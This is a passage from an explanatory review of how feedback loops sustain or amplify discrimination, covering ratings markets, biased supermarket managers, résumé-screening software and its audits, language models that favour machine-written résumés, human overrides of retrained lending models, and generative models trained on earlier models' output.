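Discrimination can also sustain itself with accurate beliefs when nobody trains at all. Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, model a platform where buyers choose sellers by their ratings. A seller's quality switches between high and low at random, at the same rate in both groups. After a sale, there is some chance that the platform corrects an outdated rating. The share of well-rated sellers who really are good is

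1 − δ/(2δ + ψα)

where δ is the rate at which quality switches, ψ is the number of sales per seller in a given period, and α is the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating.

With δ = 0.1 per month and α = 0.5, a good rating is right 92 percent of the time if well-rated sellers make two sales a month, but only 75 percent if they make 0.4. Buyers who favour one group's well-rated sellers therefore make those ratings more trustworthy, which gives other buyers a reason to favour them too. The same loop doesn't form for badly rated sellers, because extra sales make a bad rating more reliable and so drive buyers away again.

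More data helps in this market, unlike in Coate and Loury's. With very many buyers, ratings are accurate for both groups, so buyers learn almost nothing from group membership. Ratings are too uninformative for the difference between groups to matter when there are very few buyers. Unequal treatment can persist only when the number of buyers is between these extremes and matching works well enough that crowding does little to deter them. A growing platform could therefore start out fair, become discriminatory and later become fair again. Equal treatment is always possible in the model, but it may be unstable, so that a small shift in attention towards one group sets off a larger one.

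### Cashiers and biased managers in France

A study of a French supermarket chain provides field evidence that low expectations can lower performance. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied trainee cashiers on six-month contracts in 34 stores. A computer program set their schedules without regard to their preferences, so the trainees could not choose their managers, and most worked with several.

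The researchers gave the managers an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked North African names with words for incompetence. They compared how minority and majority cashiers performed under more and less biased managers. The comparison with majority cashiers matters because biased managers might be worse managers for everyone.

Under biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. They also left work earlier, and the researchers estimate that the bias cost them 2.5 percent of their pay. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9 percent more customers than majority cashiers, compared with about 2 percent more overall, a difference that could be due to chance. The average minority cashier ranked at the 79th percentile on days with unbiased managers and at the 53rd overall.

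Glover and colleagues infer that biased managers had less to do with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers of all backgrounds worked better under managers they remembered. The biased managers don't seem to have been openly hostile. Minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them, and were less likely to say that they got cleaning duty under them.

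This is good evidence that a manager's attitude can change how people perform, but it isn't evidence for the training decision in Coate and Loury's model. Cashiers keep their skills from one day to the next, so a lack of training can't explain why the same people did worse on some days. The effect is also faster to reverse than a lack of training would be, since a change of manager was enough.

The study suggests how this effect could enter hiring. If the chain judges applicants by how similar people performed in the past, it will underestimate how well minority applicants could do under fair managers and set a higher bar for hiring them. That would explain why the minority cashiers it hired were so much better on days without a biased manager. A hiring model trained on the same performance records could learn the same higher bar. But the researchers only inferred the chain's hiring standard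 from its cashiers' performance. They also had no data on which trainees received a longer contract, so they could not tell whether the managers' bias affected the chain's later decisions.

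## One vendor, 156 employers: hiring models trained on current staff

In 2014, Amazon began building software to score job applicants' résumés. It trained the software on ten years of applications, most of them from men. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that the software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as well as graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon's engineers corrected for particular terms, but they couldn't be sure the software wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The software also often recommended unqualified people, and by early 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

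The software copied an old pattern, but there is no evidence of a feedback loop. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin doesn't mention any retraining on the tool's own choices. CGTN (2026) reported in April that Amazon was launching another hiring tool, Connect Talent, which interviews and screens applicants for companies that hire in large numbers.

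### What a model learns from current staff

Many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. By May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 were using algorithms from one of them, HireVue. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies a different vendor, pymetrics, using records of its recommendations. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor supplied them but could not veto the findings.

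Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. To build a model for a job, pymetrics asks at least 50 people who already do that job to play the same games. Their results serve as positive examples, and those of random people in pymetrics' database serve as negative ones. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58 percent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rejected nearly all the others, since each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

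Most of the people used as negative examples never tried the job, and some might be very good at it. The model therefore estimates how closely an applicant's play resembles that of current staff, not how well the applicant would do the job. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) reports that pymetrics asks employers for high performers, but even these are people the employer chose to hire.

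An old hiring pattern can enter the model this way even though pymetrics leaves demographic data out of the training. Suppose that 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B answer quickly in the games, but speed has nothing to do with success in a certain job. If half the applicants come from each group, 55 percent of applicants answer quickly. If earlier recruiters hired nine people from A for every one from B, 67 percent of current staff do. The model will therefore treat quick answers as a sign of a suitable applicant. If it recommends exactly the applicants who answer quickly, it will pass 70 percent of A and 40 percent of B without using any data on group membership.

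### The impact ratio, job by job

US regulators compare such rates using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the example, the ratio for group B is 40/70, or 0.57. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, looks for a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Bommasani and colleagues call this combination adverse impact. It can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

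The significance requirement makes jobs with few applicants hard to judge. If a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, but chance could easily produce a difference that large, so the job doesn't count as having adverse impact.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. They then separately tested each position where enough applicants had reported their race.

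| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

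Pooling data across jobs can hide differences between groups because they can cancel out. Suppose one job's model recommends 70 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, while another job's model does the reverse. The ratio of the lower recommendation rate to the higher is 0.64 for each job, but the pooled ratio is 1. Bommasani and colleagues argue that each position needs its own test because the US standard applies to particular jobs at particular employers. The same problem affects bias-audit laws, since official guidance for New York City's law appears to pool a vendor's data across employers.

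With hundreds of tests, some positions will fail by chance. For Black applicants, 136 positions failed at first. The researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent, which left the 82 in the table. If Black applicants to those 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed.

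Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race, so many positions had too few identified applicants to test. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some adverse impact as a result. Their findings are strong evidence that many models passed Black applicants at much lower rates. But the researchers had no independent measure of job performance, so they can't tell how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

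### How models passed the bias test and then failed

All this happened even though pymetrics tries to remove bias before releasing a model. Its data scientists search through combinations of game measures for a model that predicts well and has an impact ratio above 0.8 for every racial group and for both sexes. If they can't find one, they don't release any.

Wilson and colleagues examined this process in 2020, in an audit that pymetrics paid for. They confirmed that the software ran the test correctly, and they could not get a biased model past it even by manipulating the training data. But the test measures fairness on a reference group, usually of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group. Wilson and colleagues warned that this group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job.

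The per-position results suggest that this was a serious weakness. A model might recommend 60 percent of white people and 50 percent of Black people in the reference group, for a passing ratio of 0.83. If the Black applicants for one job play a little differently and only 45 percent of them pass, the ratio falls to 0.75. The records contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, so each model served about three positions on average, each with its own applicants. The search could also add to the problem, since data scientists try many combinations and keep the best one that passes, and that one may have passed partly because it happened to suit the reference group.

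In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) promises to check models in use frequently because the applicant pool can affect the results. Wilson and colleagues add that pymetrics withdraws a model that fails these checks and trains a replacement, but they did not audit that part of the process. The later study doesn't report how long the failing models stayed in use.

Of the 772 positions, 690 showed no clear adverse impact on Black applicants. Many more might have shown it without the vendor's search for fairer models. To find out, researchers would need to compare the models with versions built without the fairness requirement, or with whatever each employer used before.

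### Rejection by all ten

When many employers use one vendor, the same person may also fail everywhere they apply. Of the applicants who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent were recommended for none, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that is about 21 people. Most applicants, 84 percent, applied to just one.

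If every position rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average in the data, and the decisions were independent, 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about one in 6,000 people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact baseline, based on the actual rejection rate of each position that people applied to. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected from all of them was higher than this baseline.

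Decisions don't have to agree very often to produce such a result. Suppose everyone applies to ten positions, and half of the applicants face an 80 percent chance of rejection at each one while the other half face a 20 percent chance. The average rejection rate is 50 percent, but 5.4 percent of applicants will be rejected from all ten. If everyone faced a 50 percent chance at each position, only 0.1 percent would be rejected from all ten.

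Part of the agreement certainly comes from the vendor's method. The company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application within the next 330 days, so one bad session can count against someone for most of a year. Different employers also shared 42 of the models. Someone who applies to two employers with the same model gets the same score from both, though few applicants did this.

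Real differences between applicants could also explain some of the agreement, since a poor candidate will fail at many firms even if each uses its own method. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of universal rejection in that experiment closely matched the independent baseline, and the researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening.

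This comparison has two weaknesses. The economists had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had no strong or weak candidates to agree about. Bommasani and colleagues also had to treat different résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and certain other details. The experiment therefore can't show how often separate employers would reject the same real people, whose abilities vary widely. The pymetrics results show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering the shared vendor causes.

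### Twenty-five applications instead of ten

The people rejected for every position they applied to may have applied for the wrong jobs. The researchers could test this because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and had the company score their game results with 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, so none of the 939 would have been rejected by every model.

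But nobody applies for every job. For a more realistic test, the researchers expanded each applicant's set of models to cover other jobs that person might plausibly have applied for. If Ana had applied through model 1, and another applicant had applied through models 1 and 2, they added model 2 to Ana's set. The average set grew from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew a fixed number of models at random from each set and counted the people whom all of those models rejected.

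Applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. The exact number is uncertain, since 0.1 percent of 939 people is about one person. These figures also cover only the first stage of hiring, because a recommendation sends an application to a recruiter but doesn't guarantee an interview.

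### The missing half of the loop

The pymetrics records cover part of a possible feedback loop. An employer's past choices determine who its current staff are, pymetrics trains the model on data from those staff, and the model affects which applicants recruiters consider. The loop would be complete only if the employer hired some of the recommended applicants and pymetrics used them as positive examples for a later model.

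The data don't show whether this happened. Bommasani and colleagues could not see whom the employers hired or whose results went into the next model. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics studies the performance of recruits and uses "updated data" when it replaces a failing model, but they don't specify whether those data include people whom the old model had recommended. They probably include some, since the current staff used to build a new model a few years later will probably include people who passed the old one.

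In the example with quick answers, the model recommends only applicants who answer quickly. If the loop were completed, these recruits would replace the old staff and the share who answer quickly would rise from 67 to 100 percent, so the next model's training data would favour them even more strongly. Group B's share of the staff would also rise, from 10 to 36 percent, because B supplies 40 of every 110 applicants who answer quickly. It would then stay there, although B makes up half the applicants and would do the job equally well, so a weaker form of the old recruiters' preference would become entrenched.

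A bias test that worked perfectly on real applicants would block that model because its impact ratio is 0.57, but would allow a model with a ratio of 0.8, under which group B would settle at 44 percent of the staff. The test compares a model's recommendations with the applicants, not current staff, so it would limit the gap in every round of retraining but not close it. In 82 positions, the limit failed for Black applicants.

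Sharing a model between employers could strengthen the loop by hiding the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 capable people apply to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 60 of them. If the employers make independent mistakes, all five reject only about eight people. The other 92 pass at least one employer's screening, and an employer that hires them can see that they work well. If all five use the same model, they reject the same 60 people, and none of the five sees those people at work.

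However, a success elsewhere corrects a model only if somebody uses the information. The pymetrics method takes its positive examples from the client's own staff, so a person who does well at another firm may never affect the model that rejected them. A vendor is well placed to change this, because it could compare results across clients and recommend a few unfamiliar applicants as exploration. With 156 clients, it would also have more to gain from what it learned than any firm in Komiyama and Noda's market, where firms hire once and leave.

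### Language models that prefer machine-written résumés

Newer screening tools use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and many applicants use the same models to write their résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model favours its own writing. The study used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. Nine models each wrote an opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, shown in random order, and chose the one it rated stronger.

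Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries to the human-written ones. Some of this preference could reflect better writing, so the researchers adjusted for measurable features such as length, tone and vocabulary. The larger models still preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. An 82-point preference, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o, means that a model picks its own summary 91 percent of the time and the human one 9 percent. Smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest had none. In a separate check with 18 human judges, three of the larger models kept choosing their own summaries even where the judges thought the human version was better.

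Much of this "self-preference" may be a preference for machine-written prose in general, which would produce the same result. When the choice was between two models' summaries, the pattern mostly disappeared. After adjustment, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 had no clear preference. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries, by 12 to 16 points. When Xu and colleagues used the human judges' choices as the measure of quality, none of these preferences was statistically significant.

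To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each simulation, five candidates each had a human-written and a machine-written résumé, and all ten résumés competed for four places. Résumés written by the same model that did the screening were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to those in use now.

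Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 points and LLaMA 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote worked better, reducing the preference by 60 to 71 percent. But adding two models that voted at random would halve any preference, including a justified preference for the better candidate. The study doesn't report how much the vote harmed the screening.

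Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of hiring could lock in the favoured style. Their experiment didn't test this, since the résumés stayed the same whatever the models chose and nobody retrained a model on the selected ones. Applicants who learned which model an employer used might switch to it, which would change the data for any later model. If everyone switched, the advantage would disappear. It would last if some applicants couldn't afford the right tool or didn't know which one to use, and a model later trained on the successful résumés could learn to prefer that style.

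## An experiment on people who can override a model that keeps learning

Screening software like pymetrics' recommends candidates, but a recruiter can still reject them. Loan officers and judges can often override a model's advice too, and some laws require this power as a protection against discrimination. But if an organisation keeps retraining its model, each override also affects what the next version learns.

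In *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning*, Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem in a setting that resembles loan approval. They found that continual retraining can make a model less discriminatory over time, but that people with the authority to override the model can hinder this improvement and can make an initially unbiased model discriminatory. The simulations used existing data, not staff overriding a live model, so they are evidence that overrides can have these effects but not of how often they do.

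### Lending as a game of trust

*The Terminator of Social Welfare?*, a 2020 working paper by an overlapping team (Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues), had already studied the self-correction without human overrides. Its data came from a game that first-year economics students at a large German university played online between 2016 and 2019.

Two players start with 10 units of money each. The first decides whether to send hers to the second, who then decides whether to send his own 10 in return. The researchers double whatever a player sends, so both end up with 20 if both send. If only the first player sends, she is left with nothing and the other has 30. The first player is much like a lender, and the second is much like a borrower.

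Every student stated in advance how they would respond in the second role, so the researchers knew what each would have done even if nobody trusted them. The stakes were low, at one euro per unit, and only a randomly chosen 5 percent of participants received any money.

After cleaning the data, the researchers had records of 1,051 students. They used about three-quarters of the records to train a model to predict whether someone would return the money, based on 16 characteristics such as gender and personality scores. The other 256 students formed a population in which the system played the first role. It sent the money if the predicted chance of getting some back was at least 50 percent.

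Women returned the money slightly more often than men, 75 percent of the time compared with 69 percent. To create a bias against women, the researchers changed which women were included in the training data. In the most extreme version, none of the women had returned the money, and the model gave women an average 3 percent chance of returning it. In a milder version, 20 percent of the women had returned it.

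### How retraining corrected the model

The system made decisions about 64 people from the population in each of 100 rounds. The researchers added a person's characteristics and response to the training data only if the system trusted that person. They then retrained the model for the next round.

At first, the most biased system trusted only about one woman in 100, or roughly one every three rounds. But most of them returned the money, which contradicted the original data. The few new records raised its estimates for similar women, so the system trusted more of them and collected more records.

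The researchers measured the model's error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual response, counted as 1 or 0. After 50 rounds, the error had fallen from 0.70 to 0.17 for women and from 0.37 to 0.04 for men. In the milder version, both errors fell to 0.04, which removed the gap.

Part of this improvement is probably memorisation. Each of the 256 people took the second role about 12 times in 50 rounds, so the model could learn how particular individuals behaved. The error of 0.04 is far lower than the 0.21 that would result from predicting a 69 percent chance for every man. Yet before any retraining, even the unbiased system could hardly distinguish people who would return the money from those who wouldn't. Of those it trusted, 72 percent returned the money, and 71 percent of those it turned away would have done so. Bauer, Pfeuffer and colleagues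 acknowledge the overfitting but treat it as secondary to whether the bias shrinks.

The result for women is easier to apply elsewhere, since predicting 75 percent for every woman would give an error of 0.19, close to that of the most biased model. A bank that mostly sees new applicants might correct its estimate for a whole group in this way, but it couldn't expect the accuracy that comes from seeing the same people repeatedly.

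### What an override removes

Suppose a model gives an applicant named Anna a 70 percent chance of repaying and recommends a loan, but the loan officer distrusts women and refuses. If the officer had approved the loan, Anna's repayment or default would have helped test both the officer's opinion and the model's estimate. Because the officer refused, no one finds out whether she would have repaid, and neither the officer nor the next model learns anything from her case. When a similar woman applies a month later, the officer has no new reason to decide differently.

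Overriding a rejection has the opposite effect. If the model recommends refusing Anna a loan and the officer lends to her anyway, the lender finds out whether she repays, which it would otherwise never have learned.

Both kinds of override could have made a large difference in the students' game. The most biased system assessed about 31 women per round and trusted one every three rounds. If a person had vetoed half of those decisions to trust, the system would have gained one new record about a woman every six rounds. Vetoing all of them would have stopped the correction. But a person who trusted a tenth of the women the system rejected would have added about three records per round, roughly ten times as many as the system produced alone.

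Overrides could also corrupt a model that starts out unbiased, though it is less obvious how. In another invented example with applicants from North and South, 70 percent of each group would repay, and the model recommends 1,000 people from each. The officer approves everyone from North but refuses half of those from South. The next model's estimate for South depends on whom the officer refused and how the lender records the refusals.

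| Share of refused South applicants who would have repaid | South's recorded repayment rate if refusals stay blank | South's recorded repayment rate if refusals count as defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (refusals unrelated to risk) | 70% | 35% |
| 50% (officer refuses the worse risks) | 90% | 45% |
| 80% (officer refuses the better risks) | 60% | 30% |

North's recorded rate is 70 percent throughout. If the lender requires at least a 65 percent chance of repayment and the model scores people only by group, the next model will reject South applicants in four of the six cases. The discrimination can then continue after the officer leaves, because a fair successor who follows the model's recommendations will also reject them.

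*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. Past bias carries over if the model learns to predict the human's decision, or if the data count everyone the human rejected as a failure. Otherwise, the model may reverse the discrimination, for example when the officer refuses only the worse risks from South and the group's recorded rate rises to 90 percent.

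According to SAFE's *Algorithmic Discrimination*, a project page from the Frankfurt institute behind this research, retraining reduces discrimination only if the people using the model don't keep discriminating. That seems too strong as a general rule. An officer who refuses half of South's applicants regardless of risk is discriminating, but South's recorded repayment rate stays correct if the outcomes for refused applicants are left blank. The model then has half as many repayment records from South to learn from, so any error in its estimates would take longer to correct.

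### Do real overrides add information?

The students' choices can't show how much people discriminate when they override a model, because the first player in the original game knew nothing about the second. Field studies are better evidence of how good real overrides are.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release or detain defendants. The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who was simply stricter would not look more accurate.

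On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

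This matters for retraining because a judge who does worse than a coin flip releases people who are riskier than a random selection. The court's records then make defendants look more dangerous than they are, much as South looks worse when the officer refuses its better risks. However, Angelova and colleagues found similar results for defendants of different races, so their study doesn't show that overrides would bias a retrained model against one group.

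*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. A model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A randomly assigned officer then interviews the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The officers' changes to the model's recommendations raised profits on average. These changes helped more when officers had learned things that are hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayment, and less when officers came from the same town as the borrower or were working at peak hours.

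The study covers only loans that the company approved in 2024, so it leaves out applicants whom the model would have accepted but an officer refused. Those are the overrides that remove evidence about repayment. The company could partly fill this gap with its records from 2021 until mid-2023, when it let the model decide alone. Those records show how applicants repaid when no officer could refuse them, though the company has since sought a broader range of customers.

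People may also fail to notice when a model is biased. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased system. They followed the advice 55 percent of the time in both cases, so they overrode the biased system often, but no more often than the fair one.

Instructions might help with this. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), co-written by Oliver Hinz, who also worked on the simulations of overrides, is further evidence that human authority need not do harm. In its field experiment, bankers at a European savings bank had the final say over AI investment advice and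 did not make it worse through inefficient overrides.

In some settings, distrust of a model also protects its training data. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, examined how a medical model's false alarms can increase as its predictions affect the data used to train later versions. Clinicians' scepticism about the predictions greatly weakened this loop. When doctors record the diagnosis they reached independently, they keep the model's mistakes out of the records. A loan officer's decision to refuse a loan is different because it leaves the lender with no repayment record.

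No field study appears to have followed overrides into a retrained model and measured whether it became more or less discriminatory.

### Logging overrides and exempting some cases

A lender has to record its overrides before it can find out what effect they have. For each case, it needs the model's version and recommendation, the officer's decision and reason, and the eventual outcome, which should be left blank after a refusal. The Chinese lender already requires its officers to write down their reasons.

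A log would show whether officers veto one group's loans more often, but not whether those vetoes are justified. To test that, the lender could approve a random sample, say one in ten, of the loans that the model recommended and officers refused. Officers would record their decisions without knowing which refusals would be overruled.

In the example where the officer refuses the better risks, this would produce 50 loans from the 500 refusals in South, and about 40 of the borrowers would repay. That 80 percent rate, compared with 60 percent among the people the officer approved, would be good evidence that the vetoes were misguided.

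The lender also has to weight these loans when it retrains the model. If it adds them unweighted to the 500 ordinary ones, South's recorded repayment rate rises only from 60 to 62 percent, still below the 65 percent cutoff. Inverse weighting counts each exempt loan ten times, which gives 300 repayments from the ordinary loans and 400 from the exempt ones out of a weighted total of 1,000, or the correct 70 percent. With only 50 exempt loans, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the lender might need to pool several rounds before changing its policy.

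The exemption has drawbacks, since some of the loans will default, and officers may take less care if they know that a draw can overturn their decisions. A lender would probably want to keep some refusals out of the draw, such as those for suspected fraud, and would learn nothing about those applicants. It would also learn nothing about people whom both the model and the officer reject, unless it approved some of them as exploration.

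Random exemptions are harder to justify in court, where releasing someone a judge wants to detain could put other people at risk. The method that Angelova and colleagues used is a partial substitute that requires no extra releases, because it relies on existing differences between strict and lenient judges. It works only if courts assign cases more or less at random and some judges release most defendants, whose behavior can then be observed.

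An organisation could also randomly choose which people can override the model, instead of randomising individual cases. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied lenders who used machine-generated credit scores and gave a random half of them a slider to adjust the scores. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the lenders with more discretion reduced credit risk more on average. To study feedback, researchers would also need to retrain a separate model on each half's records and test both models on the same new applicants, including some whom neither model would approve.

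## Generative models trained on what earlier models produced

A lender's model affects which repayments enter the records, but borrowers still decide whether to repay. Generative models, which produce text or images, can affect later training data more directly, because their output can become part of it. People post that output online, and developers collect web pages to train later models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of the web pages open to such collection contained text that AI had written or edited. Before 2022, the share was close to zero. If a model describes nearly every nurse as a woman, later models may learn the stereotype from its descriptions as well as from human ones.

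### When the previous model supplies the labels

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out when this kind of loop makes a bias worse. In their setting, developers train a first model on examples that people labelled, such as photos tagged "doctor" or "nurse". In each later round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k more. The developers add both sets to the old data and train a new model from scratch. This is a restricted form of performative prediction, since the model affects the labels but not which photos people take.

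Suppose people have labelled 60 percent of a set of hospital photos "nurse" and 40 percent "doctor", but nothing in the photos shows who is a nurse and who is a doctor. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every new photo "nurse", so the split becomes 100 to 0. A model that samples its answers will choose "nurse" at random 60 percent of the time, so the split will stay near 60 to 40.

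The dataset changes more slowly than the output because it keeps the old labels and gains new human ones. Suppose it starts with 1,000 labeled photos, and each round adds 800 labels from a model that always picks the likeliest answer and 200 from people. The share of nurse labels rises to 76 percent after one round and 87 percent after five, approaching 92 percent with further rounds.

Sampling makes the model less accurate. In this example, the most likely answer is right 60 percent of the time and a sampled answer only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the model that always gives the most likely answer, which distorts the data more.

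### A limit on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the model's output has nearly the same bias as its training data, whatever the labels in those data. "Bias" can be any average the researchers track, such as the share of photos labelled "nurse", and δ is the largest difference in bias between output and data. For a good sampler, δ is close to zero. For the model that always gives the most likely answer, the difference is 40 percentage points when the data are split 60 to 40, and it approaches 50 when they are almost evenly divided.

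They prove that if δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the model's expected bias never differs from that of the human labels by more than

(m + k)/m × δ

Let b be the model's long-run excess bias compared with the human labels. By then, the model has supplied about k/(m + k) of the data, so the data have an excess bias of b × k/(m + k). The next model can add at most δ to that, so b is at most δ + b × k/(m + k), which rearranges to the limit above. The limit is 5δ if the model supplies 80 percent of new labels and 2δ if it supplies half, and there is no limit if there are no new human labels.

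### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

In the first experiment, half of the images showed dogs and the rest were split among nine other categories. When the model supplied 80 percent of new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. When it supplied half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset kept growing. These classifiers give the most likely answer, but Taori and Hashimoto argue that networks that fit their training data very closely can behave like samplers when the right label is uncertain.

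The second experiment used photos of activities, such as cooking, in which the people were mostly women. The human labels were 70 percent female, and the first model's labels were 90 percent female. After 16 rounds, the share reached 97 percent when models supplied 80 percent of the labels, and 95 percent when they supplied half. Labels for activities with mostly men also became more male. Most of this amplification of a social pattern happened before any feedback. The first model added 20 points and the feedback loop added five to seven, partly because the share could rise by at most 10 more.

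The third experiment compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2, an early language model. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation as a whole, while nucleus sampling picks each next word at random from the more probable ones. Human continuations contained 0.1 quotation marks on average. Over 12 rounds, GPT-2's average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. The beam search figure exceeded the theorem's limit for 12 rounds, which is possible because beam search doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

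Toxic language, by contrast, fell from 23 percent of the human text to 14.5 percent of the first model's output, and feedback with beam search lowered it further to 11.5 percent. The loop amplified the model's own departure from the data, which in this case was towards less toxic language.

To remedy this, Taori and Hashimoto trained the beam-search model five times as long, so that it fitted its data more closely and behaved more like a sampler. It ended with 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7. But its text was less coherent, and the share of it that was memorised rose from 11 to 25 percent.

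A generative model that faithfully reproduces the proportions in its training data doesn't amplify a bias, but it can still entrench one. If a 60 to 40 split is the result of past discrimination, a perfect sampler will reproduce it. Taori and Hashimoto also assume that human labels never change. If society does change and new human labels are evenly split, the dataset has to double before the old ten-point excess halves, even when people supply all the new data. If a perfect sampler supplies 80 percent of the new data, the dataset has to grow 32-fold, because most of the additions repeat the old split.

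### Chains of models that forget

Sampling is also more likely to lose rare content when each model learns only from the one before. Suppose that 1 percent of images show members of a small group, and each new model trains on 100 images from its predecessor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 shows the group, and then no later model can bring it back. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the gradual loss of the original data's variety. It can remove anything rare, even without prejudice. A stereotype about nurses is a common pattern, so it can survive or strengthen while rare content disappears.

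*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) simulated such chains with two datasets of digits, coloured to create artificial groups, and two of faces. In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned. On the digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations, and the gaps between groups widened. On FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race and gender, accuracy at recognising gender fell from 57 percent to chance level within ten generations.

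A developer could easily have missed this, because each classifier appeared nearly 100 percent accurate, with no difference in error rates between groups, when the researchers tested it against its predecessor's labels.

In the other main set of experiments, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's images. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the gender that the researchers treated as the minority eventually fell to 0 percent of the output. This is model collapse affecting a group's representation, but it provides little evidence about stereotypes because the images were useless for training a classifier within five generations.

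Wyllie and colleagues say that minority representation can decline even when the starting data are unbiased. Their evidence is mixed. In the chain of generators, the FairFace images deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced. In the chain of classifiers, the first generator produced too few faces from six of the seven racial groups, so a single step caused much of the decline in representation.

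### Curated batches

Their remedy changes the small batches of examples on which a model trains. Suppose a batch has 100 places and the data has two groups and two labels. The method draws 125 examples and tries to give 25 places to each combination of group and label. If only ten of those examples show minority members with the favourable label, the method includes all ten and fills the empty places at random from the remaining examples.

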